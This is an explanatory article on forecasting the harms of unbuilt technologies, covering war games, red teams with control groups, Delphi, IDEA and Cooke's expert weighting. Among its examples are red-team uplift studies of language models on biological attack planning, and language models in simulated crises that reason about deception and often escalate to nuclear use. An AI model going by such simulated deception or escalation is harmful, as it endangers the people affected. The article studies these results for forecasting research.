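# Forecasting harms from technologies not yet built: war games, red teams, expert elicitation and superforecasting

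## What it means to forecast harm from a technology that does not exist yet

Forecasting the harms of an immature technology means judging what damage could come from something that does not exist yet, or is too new to have a usable record of accidents and misuse. In February 2019, a panel of academics, police, officials and business people had to say which crimes using artificial intelligence (AI) would matter most over the next 15 years. With few past cases to count, the panel had to rely on judgement, as does anyone else in its position. There are several methods for making that judgement more disciplined than a guess.

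### Why ordinary risk estimation fails

A motor insurer estimates next year's crashes largely by counting earlier ones. Where accidents are too rare to count, engineers estimate the risk by analyzing how a machine's parts could fail. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking the accident into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the results. The engineers could do this because they knew what the parts were and roughly how each one failed.

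*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why the same approach is poorly suited to advanced AI. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Its abilities can change suddenly as developers improve it, and the harm depends heavily on who uses it and where. Attackers find new methods and defenders respond, so the probabilities change while analysts are estimating them.

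Forecasters also lack a record of past losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), assumes loss sizes because insurers have no systematic history of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects the data to grow quickly, but it also expects tables of past losses to go out of date quickly, since the systems that caused the losses will soon differ from the ones on sale. Realistic testing could substitute for loss data, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) judges testing under conditions close to real use to be infeasible. Jackson and colleagues do see some progress in cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems on simulated networks.

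A technology can have hundreds of millions of users and still be immature for a forecaster, because wide use does not guarantee a usable record of harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found many documented cases of AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played any part.

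### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic argument against waiting for evidence of harm comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is the Collingridge dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

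Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, ask what might have happened if psychologists had built mock social media and watched people use it before real platforms existed. They might have noticed users comparing themselves unfavourably with others, or outrage making political divisions look wider than they were, early enough for designers to act. This is a thought experiment, and nobody can show that designers or legislators would have listened. The history of genetically modified food is stronger evidence. Companies and regulators in the 1990s failed to foresee how strongly the public would object, and some of the mistrust remains 30 years later.

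*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep their technologies correctable, rather than rely on better prediction alone, by holding several options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and stopping any one system from becoming too entrenched to replace. Many small plants, for example, make it easier to change course later than a few enormous ones do. If he was right, a forecast can be useful without being accurate in every detail, because it can still show which commitments would be hard to undo. The advice is weaker where a single early event could do irreversible damage, because there may be nothing left to correct. Decisions about such harms need some estimate of likelihood, however rough.

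### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Is this technology dangerous?" is really three questions. What could go wrong? How would people respond? And how likely is it?

A small drone that can fly to an address without a pilot raises three kinds of questions. Whether a smuggler could use it to drop drugs into a prison is a question about what could go wrong, and one successful test flight would answer it. Whether prisons would then hang nets over their yards, and whether smugglers would go back to bribing guards, are questions about response. How many prisons will find such a drone within five years is a question about likelihood, and the test flight barely helps answer it.

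Much confusion about AI risk comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Jackson and colleagues object to this, arguing that an AI system's capabilities are sources of risk and should not count as risks in themselves. A high score on a hacking test shows that a system has a skill, but not who will use it, against whom, or whether the target will have fixed the weakness by then.

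People's responses to a technology are the easiest part of a forecast to neglect. Rahwan and colleagues cite the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should foresee the traffic jam as well as the car. In their own research, they asked people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. As citizens, people wanted cars that save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy cars that protect the passengers. An engineer's list of faults would not have revealed this conflict. The researchers acknowledge that people today may be poor stand-ins in such experiments for the people who will one day live with the technology.

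### Four ways of organising judgement

A war game is an exercise in which people play opposing sides and their decisions change what happens next. It starts from a scenario, which is a description of events that could happen, with no probability unless someone states one. Players make their moves, and rules or umpires decide the results in a step called adjudication. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists several ways to adjudicate, from an expert's ruling to a computer simulation. The game produces a chain of decisions and the players' reasons for them, so the method is designed to explore how people would respond. In a tabletop exercise, which is less structured, participants talk through their response to a scripted crisis.

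War games are poorly suited to estimating likelihood. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Different players make different choices from the same starting point, and chance also affects the result. A committee of the US National Academies heard US Army speakers mention war games so often that it suspected many of them considered gaming their most important forecasting tool. The committee's chapter, *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026), says that gaming is "not technically a forecasting tool". Several experts also told the committee that traditional games suit only near-term technologies, because too much about distant ones is uncertain, which limits their use for technologies that nobody has built.

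In a red-team exercise, a team plays the attacker to find out how something could be misused or broken. The team needs a target, which may be a finished product, a prototype or a design on paper, and it produces a list of weaknesses, sometimes with a working demonstration. A successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety because the team may only have run out of time or ideas. Military writers use the term more broadly. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, applies it to any independent use of structured critical thinking to improve a decision or a product.

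Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for estimating how likely a harm is by collecting probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. The organisers supply precise questions and whatever evidence exists, and the experts usually give some measure of their uncertainty along with their estimates. In the best-known version, Delphi, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi because historical data are scarce. Elicitation still needs some data, though. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier figures to check themselves against.

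A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many people answer questions with probabilities, which the organisers later score. The organisers write the questions and decide how each will be settled, and forecasters may revise their probabilities as news comes in. Tournaments are also meant to estimate how likely something is, but they add a record of who has been right before. A superforecaster is someone whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Scoring has to wait for events, so forecasters get no feedback on a question about 2040 until that year.

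### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

To score a forecast, people must first agree on what would make it true. Resolution means judging a forecast true or false by criteria fixed in advance. "Drones will become a serious problem for prisons" cannot be resolved, because honest people could disagree about whether it had happened. A resolvable version would be "By 31 December 2030, official inspectors will have reported pilotless drones delivering drugs to at least ten prisons in England."

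The probability of harm also depends on which event the forecaster chooses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that the same harm can look improbable for one use of an AI system and probable for a year of use by everybody. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some injury, independently of the others. Across a million conversations, the chance of at least one injury is about 63%. A company may quote the smaller figure and a critic the larger one without disagreeing about the facts.

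For a single yes-or-no question, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the prison question 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If you believe an event has a 10% chance, your expected score is 0.09 if you say 10%, 0.10 if you say 0%, and 0.13 if you say 30%.

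Because those gaps are small, it is hard to tell which forecasts of rare disasters are better. If a catastrophe does not happen this year, the person who gave it 1% scores 0.0001 and the person who gave it 10% scores 0.01. Both scores look excellent, but one of the forecasts may be wrong by a factor of ten, and it could take many years, or many similar questions, to learn which from the scores.

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is desirable, but a calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose there are 100 possible harms, of which ten occur. One forecaster gives every harm a 10% chance. Another gives 50% to 20 harms, including all ten that occur, and zero to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score (0.05 against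 0.09) and tells the authorities which 20 harms to focus on.

The first forecaster was relying on a base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. A base rate is usually a sensible place to start, but a new technology makes it hard to say which past cases are comparable. Even a record with no events can help a little, because *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how frequent they can be. If the chance of an attack were 10% a year, for example, the probability of 30 years in a row without one would be only about 4%. But the limit describes the world before the new technology arrived, and the worry is that the technology will make attacks more frequent.

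Three more terms help when the forecast is a list of harms. A hit is a predicted harm that occurred. A miss is an unpredicted harm that occurred. A false alarm is a predicted harm that had not occurred by its predicted date.

The last definition shows why a bare list of scenarios is hard to score. Without dates, no scenario can be counted as a false alarm, because it may still happen. Without probabilities, a panel can also pad its list without penalty. A panel that names 200 dangers will probably miss fewer than one that names ten, and the dangers that never occur don't count against it. Ranking the dangers helps somewhat, because a later reader can compare the order with events, but a ranking doesn't show whether the panel expected the top danger to harm a hundred people or a million.

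In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with a stated degree of confidence, and most offered no simple baseline for comparison. Scenario writers often don't aim to predict. The National Academies describe scenarios as a way to illustrate a range of possibilities and unsettle existing beliefs, which a scenario may do well without estimating how likely any of those possibilities is.

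### When a warning changes the outcome

Forecasters also face the warning problem, which no scoring rule removes. A forecast that prompts prevention can look wrong because people believed it. Suppose a forecaster gives a harm a 70% chance, the government bans the product in response, and the harm never occurs. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have earned, and is recorded as a false alarm, even though it may have helped prevent the harm.

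Scientists have faced a similar problem in predicting environmental harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes early research on global warming and the ozone hole, in which researchers predicted damage before anyone had detected it. They wanted to prevent the damage but could not prove that it was coming. Their predictions were partly meant to prompt action in time, but a forecast that leads people to prevent the damage may be scored as wrong.

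A forecaster whose predicted harm never happened can also claim that the warning prevented it. Supporting that claim requires evidence that people acted because of the warning and that their actions plausibly reduced the harm, which can be hard to find. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British war game of a conflict between Germany and France, in which France fell before British troops could intervene. Shipping them across the Channel took 34 days in the game, while the Admiralty had expected seven. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with leading the army to rework its plans, and so with part of the German failure in 1914. That may well be right, but the ministry's handbook is meant to promote war games, and it also lists the Entente Cordiale among the game's results, although Britain and France signed it in 1904, the year before the game.

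Forecasters can partly protect themselves by giving two probabilities at the start, one if nobody acts and one if a named measure goes ahead. Only one of these can be checked directly against what happens. The other has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as attacks that the new defences stopped, or what happened in a country that ignored the warning.

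## Experiments with role play, war games and red teams

A prison service that wants to know how smugglers would use a self-flying drone could ask a criminologist, or it could run a war game in which some people play smugglers and others play governors and guards. A few researchers have tested which approach gives better forecasts, but on ordinary disputes rather than new technologies.

### Building a war game

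These exercises begin with a question about people's choices, such as what smugglers will try once prisons put up nets. The UK Ministry of Defence advises against war games when the sponsor needs a numerical answer. Under newer British guidance, the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, organisers agree the research question with the sponsor and check that a game can answer it. They also plan how to capture and analyse the data while writing the rules.

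The designers then decide who will play. Military designers sort players into cells by colour, with blue for their own side, red for the opponent, black for organised criminals and white for diplomats and aid agencies. The prison game would need people to play governors and smugglers. It might also need someone to play the drone's manufacturer, because designers who left it out would be assuming that it would do nothing, when it could block flights over prisons with a software update if the publicity got bad enough.

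Players also need a setting (the prison, its staff, its budget) and an account of the events that led up to the first move. Designers can limit what each cell knows, so that the governors learn about the drones only when a guard finds one. Play often runs in turns that each represent a fixed period, such as a month. Both sides choose their moves, an adjudicator works out the result, and the next turn starts from there. Dice or event cards add chance.

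The ministry distinguishes four kinds of adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. For example, a table might give nets an 80% chance of stopping each drone, and dice rolls would determine which ones get through. In free adjudication, an expert, such as a former prison officer, decides what happens. Semi-rigid adjudication uses the table but lets the expert overrule it. In consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators agree on the result.

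When nobody has built the technology, the game's designer has to guess that 80%. If the true figure is 20%, the smugglers in the game may give up on drones and go back to bribery when real smugglers would not, and every later decision will follow from that guess. The ministry warns that games which overstate or understate an effect can teach false lessons, and that umpires can become the dominant player.

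During play, note-takers record what each side decided and why. Afterwards, the players and organisers review the game in a debrief. The Hub separates first impressions from findings that analysts have checked against the data. It gives the commissioner preliminary findings within two or three days and a written report two to four weeks later.

### Putting an imaginary machine on the table

NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game uses cards to represent technologies that do not exist. Each card describes an "idea of a system", and players may use the system as if they owned it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies announced a game in Madrid (HCSS's *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* (2011)), in which engineers, analysts and officers from eight countries were to play four scenarios.

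*2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1 Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) describes a Canadian version. Over two days in Ottawa in October 2010, two teams of defence scientists, with military advice, invented systems for situations such as rescuing a kidnapped VIP or fighting pirates. A red team of officers then tried to defeat the inventions. The scientists' teams produced 18 cards, the red team produced 13, and people working alone produced 16.

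The organisers planned a second part for early 2011. Officers would first plan a mission without the cards, then receive them and see which ones disrupted the plan. The difference between the two plans would measure how disruptive a card was. This comparison is sensible but weak without a control group, because people may change a plan anyway when they look at it a second time. Measuring that effect would require a team that replanned without new cards.

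The Canadian organisers also found that confrontation exposed weaknesses in the cards but tempted the teams to try to win. They recommended adding a session in which both sides improve the cards together. The Dutch research organisation TNO took a similar view when it adapted NATO's format to assess military concepts. Van Elst's *Concept Development Assessment Games* lists "No winners, no losers" among the rules for players. A "challenge board" leads the discussion when the two sides' plans meet. In one two-day game, officers and sensor experts tried nine possible sets of sensors for a new drone in four scenarios, and TNO used the results to write the technical requirements.

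Players given a war game card for an unbuilt machine have to assume that it exists and works as described. They can explore how soldiers might use the machine and how an enemy might respond, but the game can't show whether anyone will manage to build it. Until someone builds it, nobody can compare the players' choices with real ones, so evidence on whether players behave like the people they represent has to come from past conflicts.

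### Students in other people's roles

In 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the managers of competing companies to predict how they would behave in a newly divided market. The behaviour that emerged was so far from the executives' beliefs about the market that they ignored it, but one of the company's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future". Green (2002) describes this case in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, then tests role play more carefully by comparing it with unaided judgement and with forecasts by experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

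Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everybody received a description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties had made. The unaided judges, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts.

The role players, again mostly students, each received one part and had to stay in character. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. Each group's decision counted as its forecast. Green's results below are the percentages of forecasts that matched the real decision.

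| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Manufacturer's proposed distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' revenue share | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's response over a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
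| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The drug case stands out, and its design differed from the others in that participants played only the company's board, with no opposing party to respond. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded it and recalculated the averages for the other five conflicts. Game theorists were right 28% of the time, unaided judges 27% and role players 61%, while picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. Armstrong suggested the name "simulated interaction" for role play in which the parties deal with each other, and Green adopted it.

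Some game theorists might fairly have objected that the original conflicts did not suit their methods. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), the working paper for a 2005 journal article, therefore added three conflicts of types they preferred. Across eight conflicts, 31% of game theorists' forecasts were right, compared with 32% for students using unaided judgement and 62% for simulated interactions.

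The role players had no special insight, since most were students much like the ones whose unaided judgements did no better than chance. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009; journal version 2011) tested whether they did better simply because they saw the dispute through somebody else's eyes. Participants imagined themselves in the roles in nine conflicts without acting them out. Students got 33% right and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, got 31%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups who played the roles together got 60%.

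A likely reason is that one person imagining a negotiation has to invent both sides' moves and replies. In a group, other people supply the replies, and some will be stubborn or frightened in ways a calm reader would not expect. The experiments don't isolate this mechanism, and role players also spent longer on the problem. In the steel case, the judges took about 15 minutes on average, while some of the groups talked for an hour. But game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a forecast were right only slightly more often (40% of the time) than those who spent 25 minutes or less (36%).

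Experience did not help the game theorists either. Those with more than ten years in the field got 33% right, and those with fewer than five got 39%. Experts on conflict who judged the eight cases unaided were right about a third of the time, about as often as the students.

Experts did better when they used structured analogies. In this procedure, the expert lists past conflicts that resemble the new one, rates how similar each is, and notes which of the possible decisions each past outcome corresponds to. An administrator then derives the forecast from those ratings, so the expert cannot replace it with a hunch. Experts working alone made 60 forecasts this way for the eight conflicts, and 45% were right. The method needs no actors, but like a base rate, it needs comparable past cases.

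A set of role plays can also be useful when most of the groups get the answer wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while role play put it at 42%. The contract was cancelled, so if the two figures are scored as probabilities, role play improved the Brier score from 0.77 to 0.34. A manager who saw the role-play forecast would have had good reason to prepare for cancellation.

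### How much weight the experiments can bear

Green calculated that a gap as large as the one between role players and game theorists would arise less than one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally accurate. That calculation treats every forecast as separate evidence, although the game theorists made about five each and everyone forecast the same few disputes. The number of conflicts matters more for generalising to new disputes. Role players beat game theorists in all five conflicts where the parties met. If each method had been equally likely to win each time, role players would win all five about once in 32 tries, so the result is decent evidence but much weaker than Green calculated.

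The 2004 study adds less new evidence than its totals suggest. Five of its eight conflicts had been used in earlier work, and only 30 of its 105 simulations were new.

The game theorists' forecasts were also a weak test of game theory. The game theorists were volunteers, and many seem to have used little of their theory. Green asked five economics students to rate how far each explanation applied game theory, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 2.2. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting single real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Unaided judgement is the better comparison because most organisations use it, and role play beat it in all six conflicts.

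A more serious limit for technology forecasting is that every participant chose from a short list of answers that contained the right one. In the two conflicts that Green ran himself, he pointed the list out to the role players before they began and told them they would have to match their decision to one of the options. Forecasters of a new technology have no such list, and much of their difficulty is thinking of the right possibility. Role players were good at choosing between known outcomes, but the experiments don't show that they would discover one nobody had listed.

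All the cases were disputes between a few parties who knew what they were arguing about. The result is therefore most relevant to narrow questions about response, such as whether a regulator and a manufacturer would agree on a recall, and much less relevant to how many strangers will misuse a product over ten years. Green's groups also had no umpire to decide whether a weapon or a defence worked, so the results provide no evidence that adjudication is reliable, and technology war games rely heavily on it.

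Nearly all of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Armstrong and earlier collaborators had produced the role-play results for four of Green's six conflicts. Armstrong supported Green's work and told him before review that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if he answered reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably. To his credit, Armstrong disclosed this in print and asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the experiments, but the follow-ups described here were by Green, alone or with Armstrong. A sceptic should test an effect this large on new conflicts, and until such a test reproduces it, the 60% figure is best read as promising.

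The finding has nevertheless reached military doctrine, though inaccurately. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, which states that war games are not predictive, cites Green's 2005 article as evidence that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than several alternatives. It lists simulated interaction as one of those alternatives, but that is Green's name for the role play that predicted best.

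### Red teams with a control group

A red team that succeeds with a new tool might have succeeded without it. To find out how much the tool contributed, researchers need other teams to attempt the same task without it.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) made that comparison for the research organisation RAND in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams played malicious groups and planned attacks over several weeks. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model, a program that produces text in reply to written requests. Experts scored how workable the plans were. Both groups scored poorly, with no statistically significant difference between them. The main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

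OpenAI ran a larger trial in the same month, January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored less than one point out of ten higher on accuracy than those with the internet alone, and again the difference was not statistically significant. But in a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, people using the model produced plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet.

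Good written plans may not translate into practical ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with or without language models. Few people in either group completed the main sequence of tasks, and the models made no significant difference to how many did. However, people who used the models did somewhat better on most of the individual steps.

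RAND's finding of "no significant difference" was accurate for the models it tested but out of date within about 16 months. How useful a controlled red-team study is as a forecast depends on which model the teams used and whether they had to plan a task or carry it out. Even a current study does not measure how many people would attempt an attack, because the researchers assigned the attacker's role to every participant.

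### Language models as players

Language models can also play the roles in place of people. This is attractive partly because it could save labour, though the saving may be limited. Green estimated that ten role plays of one conflict take the equivalent of 50 hours of expert time, 40 of which go on researching and writing the description. Replacing the students with software would save at most the other 10 hours.

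*Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works from 2020 to 2025 on AI in war games. It sorts games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator each have. In chess, neither has any freedom beyond the rules. In a seminar game about a future weapon, players can propose anything they can describe, and the adjudicator can respond just as freely. Language models have made it possible to automate these open-ended games, and research has shifted towards them, but they are also the hardest to evaluate because no score shows whether an outcome was reasonable.

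AI systems already play well in more rule-bound games. Matlin and colleagues cite Meta's Cicero, which matched strong human players at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before moving their armies. But a system that is good at winning may be bad at predicting what people will do. If real governors would panic and overspend on nets, a model that finds the best defence will give the prison service a wrong forecast.

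*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) offers the most direct comparison between language models and people. In the study, 214 national security experts and a set of language models played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but the models' choices could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the task. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the simulated members maintained what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

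That is a poor sign for repeating Green's results with software. In his experiments the gain appeared when people in different roles interacted, and these models did not produce much disagreement. Newer models may simulate argument better. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three recent models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises and described elaborate reasoning about the opponent, including deception. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. No human teams played the same crises, so the figure applies to the models in that game and may be a poor guide to how governments would behave.

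Running such a game a thousand times does not solve this problem. Suppose real governments would escalate in 30% of crises of some kind, while a model playing them escalates in 60%. Ten runs give a rough estimate of the model's rate, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A thousand runs cut that to about 1.5 points, which makes the estimate look more reliable even though it is still about 30 points too high for real governments.

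Repetition improves accuracy when each run is more likely to be right than wrong. If every run independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right decision, a majority of 11 runs will be right about 75% of the time. In the artists' protest, by contrast, only 29% of Green's student groups reached the real decision, and a different decision was the most common. More groups of the same kind would probably have confirmed the mistake. Runs of one language model are also unlikely to be independent, because they share the same training and therefore many of the same errors.

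Cheap runs with AI models as players are more useful for exploring how a game works. An analyst can change one assumption at a time, such as how many drones the nets stop, and see whether the players' choices change. This can show which assumptions matter most and turn up moves the designers had not considered. It does not show whether the models forecast well, and Green's conflicts are no longer a clean test of that. He put the descriptions on the internet and published the outcomes, so a model may have learned the answers in training.

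## Experiments on expert elicitation and on the effect of scenarios

A war game might show a prison service that smugglers would go back to bribing guards once it put up nets to stop drones, but not how many prisons will find a self-flying drone by 2030. To estimate that number, the service has to ask people for forecasts, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this on questions whose answers they could check.

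### Delphi

In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates anonymously over two or more rounds. Between rounds, organisers usually send them the group's median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, then ask for new estimates. The median of the final answers becomes the group's forecast. Anonymity should stop the most talkative or senior person from dominating, and the experts don't have to agree.

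In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) described experiments at RAND in which university students answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The group's median answer changed between the first and second rounds on 140 questions, moving towards the truth on 89 and away from it on 51.

The answers improved even though nobody had received any new facts. Dalkey noticed that the students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate, while those who changed mostly moved towards the middle. Suppose the truth is 100, five people say 120 and five say 200, so the average is 160. If the five at 120 keep their answers and the others move to 160, the average falls to 140, which is closer to the truth.

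The answers also converged faster than they became accurate. A panel that agrees closely after several rounds may therefore look more certain than it should, so readers of a Delphi study should check how far apart the experts were at the start.

Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

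To compare four methods of group estimation, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, divided 227 students into 44 groups and asked them to estimate ten percentages. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups (whose members estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again), 7.1 for prediction markets (in which members bet on the answer), and 7.2 for ordinary meetings. The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but only Delphi did significantly better than averaging the members' first guesses.

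Most of the benefit seems to come from asking several people and averaging their answers, and Delphi adds a little. Delphi might add more on a real panel. The students had much the same general knowledge, and Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to help more when members know different things, as a prison governor and a drone engineer would. The students also had no boss to defer to in their meetings, as members of a real panel might.

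### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Because one expert may give a 60% range and another a 90% range, the organisers convert all the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 80%. The experts then see each other's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the organisers average these second estimates.

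The main difference from the usual Delphi method is the open discussion, where experts can find out that they have been answering different questions. For example, one expert may count any drone that lands in a prison yard, while another counts only those that a prisoner reaches before the guards do.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure on 14 future measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate after discussion. The groups' 80% ranges typically contained the truth about 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Some of the largest individual improvements came from clearing up what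 a question meant.

Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy. The most accurate people were not among those their peers had recommended, so an organiser who picks a panel by reputation may miss them. But six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three quarters of the individuals, which suggests that an organiser can still do well by averaging a group's judgements without knowing who the best judges are.

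Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used IDEA to predict whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The participants' average answer was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Discussion reduced the average Brier score by 0.03, and twice as many individual estimates improved as got worse. Simple surveys in earlier projects had classified between 58% and 86% of findings correctly, so it is not clear how much of the 84% to credit to IDEA.

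Neither study had a control group that reconsidered its answers without discussing them, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering alone. Researchers in both studies also already knew the answers or could check them soon afterwards. Organisers have nevertheless used IDEA in less mature fields. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues, for which no such check was available.

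### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give all experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed the classical model to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers write target questions, which the client cares about and nobody can answer yet. They also write test questions from the same field, to which they know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.

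Experts typically answer each question with three numbers: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. On ten test questions, perfectly calibrated experts would expect 0.5 of the true answers to fall below their ranges, 4.5 in the lower half, 4.5 in the upper half and 0.5 above. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck alone, depart from this pattern at least as much as the real expert did:

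Calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ s ln(s/p))

Here N is the number of test questions, p is the expected share of true answers in each of the four parts, s is the share that fell there, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, while a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between s and p.

An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so the model also measures how narrow they are:

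Information = Σ p ln(p/r)

In this formula, r is the share of the scale that each part covers. The scale runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest values any expert gave. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the model sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best.

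Suppose a prison service asks three experts how many prisons will have found a self-flying drone by 2030. It first tests them on ten questions about smuggling with drones that a person steers. The cut-off is 0.05, and the last column shows the average of each expert's probability distribution.

| Expert | True answers below range / lower half / upper half / above range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Forecast (prisons) |
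|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former governor | 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Drone engineer | 3 / 2 / 2 / 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0 | 70 |
| Criminologist | 0 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 30 |

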